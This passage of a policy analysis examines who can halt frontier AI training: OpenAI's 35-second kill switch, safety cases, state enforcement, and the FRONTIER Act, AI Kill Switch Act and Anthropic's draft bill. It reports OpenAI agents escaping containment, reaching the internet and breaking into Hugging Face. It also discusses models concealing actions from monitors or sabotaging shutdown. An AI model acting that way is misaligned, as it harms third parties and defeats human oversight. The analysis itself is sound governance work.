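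The job's other computations may continue, but it cannot get any more output from the model. This halts reinforcement learning, which needs a constant supply of the model's own answers. Pre-training on existing text does not need those answers, so Control Room, as OpenAI describes it, would not stop a run at that stage.

The 35 seconds also start only when a person or a monitoring system orders a stop. In September, much of the delay came before the order, while staff were unsure whether to act. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI hasn't published independent tests of the system or figures on how often it has used it.

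OpenAI now requires an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough under stated assumptions. OpenAI halted the September run because its safety case assumed that the model could not reach the live internet, and that assumption had failed. OpenAI's *Safety Systems* page also lists training guidelines on technical safeguards, working practices and the investigation of incidents.

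OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says a model must also pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before release. The Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, and the board committee oversees them. The wording does not guarantee that either body will examine a particular model.

After the July incident, OpenAI also promised to clarify "decision rights", including who may pause an activity and who may approve restarting it. The company had not settled these questions for its staff when it built one of the world's most advanced AI systems.

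### What outsiders can enforce

OpenAI can change most of these measures at any time. The main exceptions are safety commitments it made in October 2025, when it reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, controlled by its original nonprofit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed the plan because they supervise charities, and agreed not to oppose it in return for the commitments.

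OpenAI's memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025) makes the Safety and Security Committee part of the nonprofit. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, may not sit on the company's board. The committee oversees safety in both development and deployment, and the memorandum promises it an "effective approval right" over the company's actions in this area. It can require safety measures, up to halting a model's release, even if the company's own thresholds would allow the release. On safety questions, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity, not shareholders' profits. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists similar commitments.

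The memorandum does not expressly let the committee stop a training run. The approval right might cover one, since it extends to safety practices in development, but the details are in a separate contract that OpenAI has not published. Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor quoted in Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025), expected the committee to have a "pretty active role". Kolter has since testified that the committee formally requested delays to model releases twice and met no resistance.

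Disputes under the memorandum go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. California's attorney general could presumably sue if the company overrode the committee, or if its directors put profit ahead of safety, but the memorandum does not let the attorney general order a halt. It requires OpenAI to give advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority and to make senior managers available for quarterly meetings, but not to report an escaped model.

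The committee's independence is also open to doubt. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee had its own staff, and noted that Kolter was the only nonprofit director who did not also sit on the company's board. OpenAI had until late October 2026 to add a second such director, and had not done so by September.

Under its frontier AI law, SB 53, California can penalise a developer for breaking its own published safety framework. But OpenAI wrote a separate document for this law, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, instead of using its Preparedness Framework. The separate document covers released models and only some risks from internal use. Not For Private Gain points out that it omits the Preparedness Framework's commitment to stop development at the Critical level. The promise most relevant to training therefore remains voluntary, because the penalties would apply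 to breaches of the narrower document.

### Knowledge, speed and self-interest

The argument for leaving the decision with the company is that it can see more and act faster than an outsider. OpenAI's staff can read a model's reasoning, inspect its internal activity and stop a job in seconds. When the company replayed the July incident with its new monitors, they raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. No outside agency could respond as quickly without a permanent presence inside the company.

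A company can also act on weaker evidence. The September model had sent a few questions to a chatbot, and nobody reported any harm. OpenAI could stop all training of its best models without having to convince anyone, but an official might have struggled to persuade a court that this incident justified doing so.

However, a developer that pauses bears the losses itself, while much of the benefit goes to others. OpenAI says its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that, days before the August announcement, Anthropic had argued that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. A firm in that position has a strong incentive to conclude that its models are safe enough to continue.

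There is no public evidence that commercial pressure caused the mistakes of June and July. OpenAI's account suggests that staff missed the importance of what they saw, and an outside official with less information might have missed it too. But that account comes from the company under scrutiny. Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, assessed the models' behaviour, not why managers let the tests continue.

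The argument for outside control is stronger for restarting than for stopping. On 7 July, OpenAI resumed its cyber tests after two days of repairs, and agents reached the internet again the next day. OpenAI also decided alone that it was safe to restart its largest run in August and its paused training in October. During a pause the models are idle, so an outside review would delay the developer and cost it money but would not expose the public to the models. OpenAI has asked Congress for mandatory national safety requirements. A law could let the developer make the immediate decision to stop, but require outside approval to resume after a serious escape. The reviewer would need direct access to the logs and the models, or it would have to rely on the developer's account of whether the repairs had worked.

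## The FRONTIER Act: emergency orders by the Secretary of Commerce

The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US House of Representatives, would let the Secretary of Commerce order a company to stop training, releasing or internally using a frontier model in an emergency. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its models' part in the Hugging Face break-in. The Commerce Department had claimed power over access to finished models in its June order against Anthropic. Section 8 of the bill would extend the department's power to training, but would require written reasons, expiry dates and a procedure for lifting an order.

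The bill grew out of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a 269-page discussion draft that the same two members released in June. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reported that the draft gave CAISI, Commerce's existing testing body, oversight and $300 million over three years, and barred states from regulating AI development for the same period. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but opposed passing it as written because it displaced too many state laws. He thought the June order showed why Congress needed to act, because it was improvised and lacked due process.

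According to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, the draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees as a single bill, so the sponsors split it up. They put the rules for frontier models in the FRONTIER Act and added the emergency power.

### Imminent catastrophic risk

Before issuing a final order, the Secretary must find that the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must do at least one of these things:

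- give help that is not publicly available in developing or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
- without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Lawful activity by the federal government and a fall in a company's share price do not count. The single-incident rule also excludes harm that builds up slowly. If a model helped thousands of criminals steal $2 billion in separate small frauds, the Secretary could not use section 8 on that ground.

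The Hugging Face break-in was a cyberattack without human oversight, but nobody has reported damage close to $1 billion. To halt OpenAI's training afterwards, the Secretary would have had to argue that the same models might foreseeably do something far worse.

The bill does not make clear how soon the harm must be expected. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Read literally, this requires only the risk to be present, and the harm itself could be years away. The Secretary could then act against almost any model dangerous enough to pose a catastrophic risk. A developer would object that this reading makes the word "imminent" meaningless. But the word cannot mean that disaster must be only hours away, because the bill treats some of these risks as leaving time for notice and a chance to fix the problem. This ambiguity matters most for training,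 because an official can rarely show that a half-trained model is about to hurt anyone.

The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new post, but may overrule that official's advice. A technical assessment is required only for a final order, and only if the Secretary has published assessment methods, which nothing requires the Secretary to do.

### What an order can cover

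The Secretary may halt all work on a model or restrict only part of it. An order can apply only to particular people, uses or means of access, or only while a specified safeguard is missing. After the July break-in, for example, the Secretary could have let OpenAI continue training its research model only if the training systems had no route to the internet.

Every order must name the developer and the model, describe where the danger arises, set a timetable for compliance and state what would lead the Secretary to lift it. It must also describe any corrective step the developer could take to remove the danger. Anthropic received none of this guidance in June.

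An order binds the developer, its affiliates and their successors, as well as anyone else who knows about the order and takes part in the prohibited work. A cloud company that rents out chips for a prohibited training run would probably be bound once it had been told about the order.

Unless the order provides otherwise, it also covers any model made by modifying the named model's weights, so a developer could not avoid it by fine-tuning a saved copy and renaming it. The order extends to later models trained in substantial part on the named model's outputs, including by distillation. It would not normally cover a new model trained from scratch on other data, and it would not bind a third party who had already downloaded the weights and was working independently.

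Section 8 contains no procedure for checking that a developer has stopped. The Attorney General could sue over a violation, but would first have to learn of it.

### A first run below the threshold

Section 8 applies to frontier models, and the bill defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" using more than 10^26 operations. A new model does not clearly meet that definition until its training run has passed the threshold. The run on 100,000 chips in the earlier example would take about 23 days to pass it. If that run were planned for 60 days, the Secretary might have no power over it for more than a third of that time.

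Other parts of the bill suggest a wider reach. A "frontier developer" includes a company that has "initiated the training" of a frontier model, which implies that a model can count before its training is complete. It would also be odd for a power over development to apply only after much of the development was over. A court might accept these arguments, but violating an order can lead to prison, and courts tend to resolve serious doubts about criminal laws in the defendant's favour.

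The bill's drafting gives a developer further grounds for objection. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, notes that some of the bill's cross-references are broken. The definition of a frontier developer, for example, relies on a "subsection (l)" that does not exist. To count as a frontier model, a model must also be available or in use in interstate or foreign commerce, and an unfinished model may not be.

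The gap mainly affects pre-training. Once a model has passed 10^26 operations, the Act covers any further fine-tuning or reinforcement learning from the start. It would therefore have covered the reinforcement learning that OpenAI paused in August if the underlying model had already passed the threshold.

Congress could fix the problem by including models that a developer is training, or plans to train, above 10^26. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* says one advantage of compute thresholds is that the figure can be known before training. The bill's wording gives up some of that advantage. Separately, the Under Secretary may raise the threshold but not lower it, so the emergency power would not cover a dangerous model trained with less computation.

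### A worked example of the clock

In an emergency, the Secretary normally starts by issuing a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary must first give the developer notice and a chance to respond and to fix the problem, unless the Secretary finds in writing that there is no time. Once served with the order, the developer has ten days to ask for a hearing.

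| Date | Day | What happens |
|---|---:|---|
| 1 March | 0 | The provisional order takes effect |
| 4 March | 3 | Deadline for sending a copy to Congress |
| 11 March | 10 | The developer applies for a hearing on the last permitted day |
| 10 April | 40 | Deadline for holding the hearing and deciding the application |
| 12 April | 42 | In this example, the Secretary issues a final order, which replaces the provisional one |
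| 15 April | 45 | The provisional order would have lapsed on this date without a final order |
| 11 July | 132 | The final order lapses unless the Secretary has renewed it |
| 9 October | 222 | A full 90-day renewal lapses unless the Secretary renews it again |

A provisional order can end sooner. If the Secretary decided the hearing application on 20 March, the order would lapse seven days later, on 27 March, unless a final order had replaced it. The Secretary can issue another provisional order against the same activity only if the facts are materially different.

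At the hearing, the Secretary must share the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it. The Secretary may choose a hearing officer to preside. If the Secretary misses the deadline for a decision, the Secretary cannot issue a final order, and the provisional order lapses on day 45.

A developer may apply at any time for the Secretary to lift an order, and the Secretary must answer within 14 days. But the bill sets no consequence for a late answer, so the order would remain in force until it lapsed or the Secretary or a court acted. A final order can be renewed indefinitely, for up to 90 days at a time, if each renewal rests on a new finding about the current facts.

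These time limits are long for a training run, though short by government standards. In 45 days, the chips in the earlier example could perform almost 2 × 10^26 operations.

### Courts and penalties

No court may review a provisional order before the Secretary issues a final one, except to hear a claim that section 8, or the Secretary's structure or authority under the act, violates the Constitution. A developer could not use this exception to argue that the Secretary had misjudged the evidence. It is less clear whether a developer could use it to argue that a particular order had violated the developer's constitutional rights.

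If the Secretary lets a provisional order lapse without issuing a final order, the company cannot challenge it through the ordinary court process. A Secretary could therefore halt a company's training for 45 days on weak evidence without having to defend the decision before a judge. Congress would receive a copy of the provisional order, but the bill requires publication only of final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order.

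Keeping judges out at first is defensible, because the evidence may be classified or hard to understand and a mistaken ruling could restart a dangerous model. But Congress could allow early review without giving up speed. The bill already keeps a final order in force during a lawsuit unless the judge rules otherwise. Applying the same rule to provisional orders would let a court start work in the first week while the model remained idle.

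The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which must set a schedule within ten days. The court may overturn or suspend the order only if it is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion", or otherwise unlawful. Under this standard, a judge asks whether the official considered the relevant evidence and gave a rational explanation, rather than deciding afresh whether the model is dangerous. The developer has 30 days to appeal a final judgment.

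Disobeying an order carries a civil penalty of up to $10 million per violation. Each day counts as a separate violation, so 45 days of disobedience could cost $450 million. Anyone who wilfully violates an order, or directs someone else to do so, faces up to ten years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million per violation. The risk of prison may matter more to executives than the civil penalty, since they would serve the sentence themselves. In an enforcement case, the developer cannot argue that a final order was invalid, so it has to challenge the order separately.

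### The exclusivity clause and the June order

The bill's exclusivity clause would let any federal official, "including the President", restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk only under section 8. No other law would authorise such a restriction unless it expressly referred to section 8. A developer could ask the court in Washington to block any action that broke this rule.

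A president who ignored the clause would be in a weak legal position. Courts defer least to presidents who act against an explicit statute, and the Supreme Court stopped President Truman's seizure of the steel mills in 1952 even though no statute prohibited it so directly. The president could still pressure the Commerce Secretary, or dismiss one who refused to issue an order.

Whether the clause would have barred the June order depends on the government's reasons for acting. Commerce had relied on national security and foreign military intelligence. David Sacks, however, had spoken of a cyber weapon, one of the dangers listed in the bill, so Anthropic could have argued that the real concern was a catastrophic cyberattack. The clause also applies when catastrophic risk is only a "substantial part" of the reason for an action, so officials could not avoid it just by adding a second reason.

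Commerce would have had the stronger argument, because it had not found that the models might kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage in one incident, or that such an incident was near. Foreign spies can also do serious harm without reaching either threshold. Under the bill's wording, the June order would probably have survived, and Anthropic would have had to rely on its objections under export-control law.

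Officials who believe that a catastrophe is imminent must give written reasons, hold a hearing if asked and accept time limits, but they may be able to shut down the same model with a private letter if they allege a lesser danger. This gives them a perverse incentive to allege the lesser danger. The clause closes only part of the gap that the June order exposed.

A clause broad enough to cover every national-security restriction on frontier models could prevent Commerce from using export controls to stop a company from sending weights to a hostile government. Congress could instead make section 8 the only route for any order that, in practice, forces a developer to withdraw a model from American users or stop training it. That would have covered the June order without affecting ordinary export controls.

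The clause binds only federal officials. A separate section overrides state rules on transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic risks. It covers closely related laws in California, New York and Illinois but does not mention state stop orders.

### Verifiers and warning signs

To use the emergency power effectively, the Secretary must learn of a danger in time. The FRONTIER Act would supply information through three tiers of duties, and the emergency power would cover all three.

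| Tier | Which developers | Main additional duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Have trained, or begun training, a model above 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Also have more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Publish and follow a safety framework; undergo a yearly audit; register |
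| Very large | Also have more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Hire an independent verification organisation |

Registration is the closest the bill comes to prior approval. A large developer may not develop or operate a frontier model without paying a fee and filing a statement about its ownership and contacts. But the Under Secretary has no express power to refuse the filing on the grounds that the model looks dangerous.

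An independent verification organisation is a private body, licensed by the Under Secretary, that judges whether a developer is adequately controlling catastrophic risks. It may inspect unredacted records, interview staff and examine systems. It must report at least every six months. If it finds that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary must then consider an emergency order but need not issue one.

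Developers choose their own verifiers, which could tempt verifiers to be lenient. The bill counters this with rules on conflicts of interest and the threat of losing a licence. A verifier whose clients fail to control catastrophic risk keeps its licence only if it identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out.

This mandatory referral route covers only the top tier, probably a handful of companies. The sponsors presented that as deliberate. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, published by his office, Rep. Jay Obernolte said the bill "focuses oversight on the largest developers and most advanced models". The narrow focus keeps costs down for smaller companies, but revenue doesn't reliably indicate how dangerous an unreleased model is. A well-funded developer with little revenue could train the world's most capable model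 without a verifier.

Smaller frontier developers would still have to report critical safety incidents, including loss of control of a model. The bill does not define loss of control. If the term covers the forbidden internet access that an OpenAI team noticed around 26 May, a report would have been due by about 29 May, almost six weeks before agents began the Hugging Face attack. However, the deadline runs from when the developer learns enough to believe an incident has occurred, and OpenAI could have argued that it did not yet know enough. The report would have gone to the Under Secretary, who must review it but has no explicit duty to alert the Secretary.

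The bill would give neither official the power to subpoena documents or search a data centre. For very large developers, the Under Secretary could partly make up for this by ordering an additional assessment at any time and obtaining the verifier's supporting materials. For other developers, the government would depend heavily on what they reported and on audits of their safety frameworks.

The Act's implementing office has a weak legal basis. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that a single line in the definitions creates the post of Under Secretary. The Secretary fills the post without Senate confirmation, unlike Commerce's other under secretaries, and the bill gives the Under Secretary no fixed term or protection from dismissal. The only official the Secretary must consult before issuing an emergency order would therefore depend on the Secretary for the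 job.

The June draft authorised $100 million a year for CAISI and special pay for technical experts. The bill contains neither provision and does not mention CAISI, yet it gives the new office 180 days to write rules on safety frameworks and verifiers. The LessWrong analysis says the sponsors could fix this as the bill advances, but expects the office to be unprepared if they do not.

Timing is another problem, because very large developers need not hire a verifier until a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first one that has room for clients. If the office used its full 180 days to write the rules, the duty could not start until about 18 months after enactment. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that favours stronger AI safeguards, warned in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the market for verifiers would take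 years to develop, while the bar on state laws would apply immediately. ARI welcomed the power to halt a model but objected that developers would still make the initial decision to release a risky one.

The bill also provides few measures between a critical report and an emergency order. Bullock complained that the June draft did not clearly require developers to act on an auditor's recommendations, and the bill improves on this only slightly. A very large developer must explain its response, and the verifier must give an opinion on whether that response is adequate, but section 5 does not expressly require the developer to fix the problem. The Under Secretary might add such a duty by regulation. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed the independent-verification model and supports the bill, asked for powers to make companies close gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent".

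Some critics of the June draft thought the new version was much better. In a statement collected by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing, called it the strongest AI safety proposal so far. Purser cited its auditing provisions and its narrower effect on state law.

### The November revision

The House referred the bill to its Energy and Commerce Committee and its Science Committee on the day of introduction. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists six sponsors, three from each party, and no later action. Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026) reports that one sponsor, the Virginia Democrat Suhas Subramanyam, sought a committee vote in September and new language on keeping models contained. Saxena reported that Obernolte later told an industry conference he hoped for a hearing in November and perhaps a floor vote in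 December.

Trahan then began to revise the bill, and on 19 November she issued a summary of a version that would displace state laws only if they were less protective. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported a week later that she had not yet published the bill text. The change would largely answer the objection that states would lose protections before the federal system was ready, but the bill would no longer set the uniform national standard that Obernolte had promoted.

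The revision would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. Better information about self-improvement could help the Secretary justify an order against internal use or an unfinished model. The reported changes do not address the exclusivity clause or the doubt over first training runs.

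Unless Congress passes the bill before its current term ends on 3 January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, but President Trump can still veto legislation. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports bipartisan support for rules on frontier models but describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain.

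## Homeland Security or a federal judge: two other assignments of the power

Two other proposals would give the power to stop a model to someone other than the Commerce Secretary. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a US House bill by the California Democrat Ted Lieu, would give it to the Secretary of Homeland Security. A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress in autumn 2026 would give it to a federal judge, who could act only if the Commerce Department asked.

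### The AI Kill Switch Act

Lieu introduced his bill as H.R. 9917 on 23 July, the same day as the FRONTIER Act. The Secretary would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the part of Homeland Security that helps defend government networks and critical infrastructure.

Much of the bill concerns preparation. Within 90 days of enactment, the Secretary must require companies to maintain the technical means to stop a model's output, cut off users and shut down the system. The Secretary must also consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing a system, disabling one of its abilities or moving work that depends on the system to an earlier version.

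Two tests determine which companies the bill covers:

- The AI system must have taken more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at the market price of cloud computing in the United States.
- The company must offer the system to others, for example as an online service, and must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates' revenue.

The amount of computation needed to meet the first test depends on the price of computing. If an Nvidia H100 chip rents for $2.50 an hour, $100 million buys 40 million chip-hours. At half the chip's top speed, those hours yield about 7 × 10^25 operations, which falls between the EU's threshold and the FRONTIER Act's. If the price halved, a model would need twice as much computation to meet the test.

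Read literally, the second test counts only what the company earned last year from this particular system, so it would exempt models released this year, which earned nothing last year. Lieu probably meant revenue from all of a company's systems of this size. The Secretary could clarify this, because the bill requires the department to update both definitions by rule within 90 days and every year after that. But the same rulemaking authority would let an official widen or narrow the emergency power considerably without going back to Congress.

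### An order after an incident

The Secretary may issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Four kinds of event count, as long as they happen outside structured testing:

- a system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- a system's unintended conduct kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million in economic damage;
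- a system conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

Only the second item requires any harm. The Secretary of Homeland Security has to show that an incident has already happened, which is usually easier than showing that a catastrophe is impending, as the Secretary of Commerce must under the FRONTIER Act. The items on concealment and loss of control could also cover warning signs that appear before anyone is hurt. However, the Secretary of Homeland Security cannot use the power against a foreseeable danger until it produces an incident. If tests showed that a model could design a dangerous virus, the Secretary would have to wait until something went wrong.

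The order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. The company must preserve the model's weights and records, notify users where practicable and confirm its compliance, which the department must then verify through an audit, an inspection or similar means. The department can also subpoena documents and testimony, a power the FRONTIER Act does not give Commerce.

Suppose the Secretary issues an order on 1 March. The company has 48 hours, until 3 March, to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force in the meantime. If it asks on the last day, the Secretary has until 8 March to answer, and under the bill, silence counts as a refusal. The company also has until 30 April to challenge the order in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

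The bill sets no end date for an order and doesn't require the Secretary to say what would lead to its withdrawal, so an order could last until the Secretary lifted it or the court set it aside. A company that disobeyed could face a civil penalty of up to $20 million a day, twice the FRONTIER Act's maximum. Other violations carry penalties of up to $2 million a day, and the bill includes no prison terms.

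### Why the bill mostly misses training

A developer with no product on the market falls outside the bill, however capable its unreleased model is. The actions the bill lists also apply to systems in use: stopping output, cutting off users, suspending accounts and shutting down. None of them involves training, so a company that had to shut down one model could start training its successor the next day.

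The Secretary could still halt some training in two ways. First, an order "may include" the listed actions, so the list is not exhaustive, and the Secretary could argue that halting further training is a proportionate response to an incident that began during training. Second, an order to stop a model's output would also halt reinforcement learning on that model, for the same reason that OpenAI's Control Room does. Neither would help much against a first pre-training run, because the model has not yet done anything that could count as an incident.

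Supporters of the bill point to the Hugging Face break-in, but the bill may not cover it. The agents escaped during a test of their hacking ability, and the bill excludes events during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The department could argue that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, and that nobody controlled the agents once they were on another company's servers. OpenAI could answer that the bill doesn't require "other structured testing" to take place in a controlled environment. The department's reading fits the bill's purpose better, since the bill would otherwise exclude some of the most serious escapes, but a court might not accept it.

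The bill never mentions training, but it might have applied more clearly to the events of May than to the later break-in at Hugging Face. In May, OpenAI's agents reached the internet without permission during training runs, which are not tests. If this counted as loss of control, OpenAI would have had 15 days to report it after becoming aware of it. One of its teams noticed the access around 26 May, so a report would have been due around 10 June, four weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

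The timing explains some of this. The text on Lieu's website is stamped 13 July, before OpenAI disclosed its models' part in the break-in. Lieu could fix the main problem with a short amendment saying that the testing exclusion ends when a system reaches computers outside the test.

The best argument against the bill is that its trigger is too easy to meet. A coding assistant that hides a failed step from a monitor may have concealed an action, and one that works towards a goal nobody set may have caused a loss-of-control scenario, even if the result is trivial. LawAI, a legal research group, noted in August that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all announced serious containment failures in the preceding weeks. A Secretary who wanted to punish one of these companies would soon have a pretext, and the order could then last indefinitely. The bill also lacks an exclusivity clause, so a company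 that satisfied Homeland Security could still receive an order from Commerce.

The bill's main safeguard against this is its proportionality requirement. A court could reject a nationwide shutdown ordered over a hidden coding error, and the Secretary must consult two other officials before acting. But the model would stay offline while the court considered the case, and the bill gives the court no deadline. An expiry date on each order would reduce the risk with little loss of safety, because the Secretary could renew the order if the danger remained.

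### Anthropic's framework and draft bill

Anthropic set out its own proposals on 10 June (Reuters, *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws*, 2026), two days before Commerce ordered it to restrict its newest models. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. They would have to test for risks from biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other three, and have an independent evaluator check their assessments.

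The framework offers several options for blocking unsafe models. An agency could fine a developer, forbid it to deploy further models or, in extreme cases, restrict access to models already in use. To limit abuse, Congress could confine the agency to acting on specific violations, such as a missing evaluation or an evaluator's finding that a model poses a significant catastrophic risk. Congress could also require the agency to sue for every remedy. Provisional measures would be available in urgent cases but would end after a set period unless a court upheld them. None of these remedies would stop a training run.

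By the autumn, Anthropic had turned some of these ideas into a draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, Commerce could ask a judge of the federal district court in Washington to suspend a model, and no other federal agency or official could suspend its development, deployment or internal use. The risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and meet much the same threshold of deaths, injuries or damage as under the FRONTIER Act. It could come only from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control, whereas the FRONTIER Act also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

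Accounts of the draft differ on whether a judge could stop training. CNA and the law firm Baker Botts, in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), describe a power to block a model's release or use. *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, who read the draft as also letting the government restrict development. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, has confirmed that a court could halt internal use as well as release, but his public reply to critics did not say whether it could halt training.

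Calvin's reading fits better with the draft's ban on action by other agencies, which expressly covers development. On the narrower reading, the draft would bar every other federal agency from suspending a training run but give Commerce no way to do so. Calvin says the draft also appears to stop states from enforcing laws or court decrees that suspend a model's development. The narrower reading might therefore leave nobody with the power to stop a run. Congress would need to settle this point before passing anything based on the draft.

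### What a judge adds and costs

Under the FRONTIER Act and Lieu's bill, an official stops a model and a court may review the decision later. Under Anthropic's draft, a judge would rule first, deciding every question "without deference" to Commerce or the independent evaluators, as Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*. The FRONTIER Act's standard of review is much easier for the government to meet.

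The main benefit is independence, because federal judges hold office for life and a president cannot dismiss one for refusing an order. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows why this could matter. In March, a judge temporarily blocked the Pentagon's supply-chain label and halted President Trump's 27 February order that federal agencies stop using the company's technology, according to CBS News' *Judge blocks Pentagon from labeling Anthropic AI a "supply chain risk"*. In August, the court found that the label was retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism, with no credible threat behind it, according to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*.

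A judge would also have made Commerce produce and defend its evidence against Fable 5 before Anthropic had to withdraw the model, and judging by the public evidence, Commerce would probably have lost.

Courts can disagree, though. In a separate case, a divided panel of the D.C. Circuit let the Pentagon exclude Claude from its supply chain, and Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic* describes the company's court results as mixed. The D.C. Circuit would review orders under Lieu's bill and hears appeals from the district court named in Anthropic's draft.

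The most obvious drawback is delay, because the developer can keep training or selling the model while the judge considers the case. In the Pentagon dispute, temporary relief took up to a month and the August ruling took more than five months. The 100,000-chip training run in the earlier example would have passed 10^26 operations within the first month.

Courts can act faster if the law allows it. Cimino compared the proposed power to how courts handle urgent workplace dangers. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi reproduces Cimino's reply and notes that, under workplace-safety law, the Labor Secretary can get a temporary court order without first notifying the employer. A judge with similar powers might be able to halt a training run within a day.

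Technical skill is harder to supply. Most federal judges have no background in AI and would hear conflicting testimony from the government's and the company's experts. A judge who owes no deference to anyone must personally decide whether, for example, a half-trained model is likely to help someone make a pathogen. The court could appoint a neutral expert, but the expert would need access to the model and time to test it.

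The required proof could be an even greater obstacle. According to Calvin, Commerce would have to show in detail why no alternative would prevent the catastrophe. The judge would also have to consider how an order would harm the developer, users and the public. Calvin objects that the draft doesn't tell the judge to weigh the harm of leaving the model alone. Anthropic could reply that the required finding of imminent catastrophe already covers that harm, but the missing instruction would be easy to add.

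The two proposals would have treated the main incidents of 2026 very differently:

| Incident | AI Kill Switch Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| May: OpenAI's agents reach the internet during training | An order is possible if this counts as loss of control | An order is unlikely, because nobody had shown an imminent risk of the required size |
| June: researchers find a jailbreak for Fable 5 | An order is doubtful, because people caused the behaviour on purpose and nobody reported harm | An order is unlikely, given that other models could do the same |
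| July: OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | The answer depends on the exclusion for structured testing | The incident is the right kind, but Commerce would have to prove an imminent risk of far greater harm |
| September: an OpenAI model in training sends questions to a chatbot | An order is possible if this counts as loss of control | An order is very unlikely |

### Acting first and arguing later

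thezvi argues that the government should take a dangerous model down first and argue about it afterwards. Workplace and chemical hazards involve ordinary amounts of danger, he writes, while a mistake with frontier AI might be impossible to undo. This argument is particularly strong for training, since a mistaken halt takes nothing away from existing users.

The best reply is that an official who can act first can also threaten to act, and a company may give in to a threat that no judge reviews. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, accepted part of this reasoning. He wrote that even someone who takes safety seriously might want to limit the emergency power if they did not trust the executive branch, because a president hostile to one AI company could easily abuse it.

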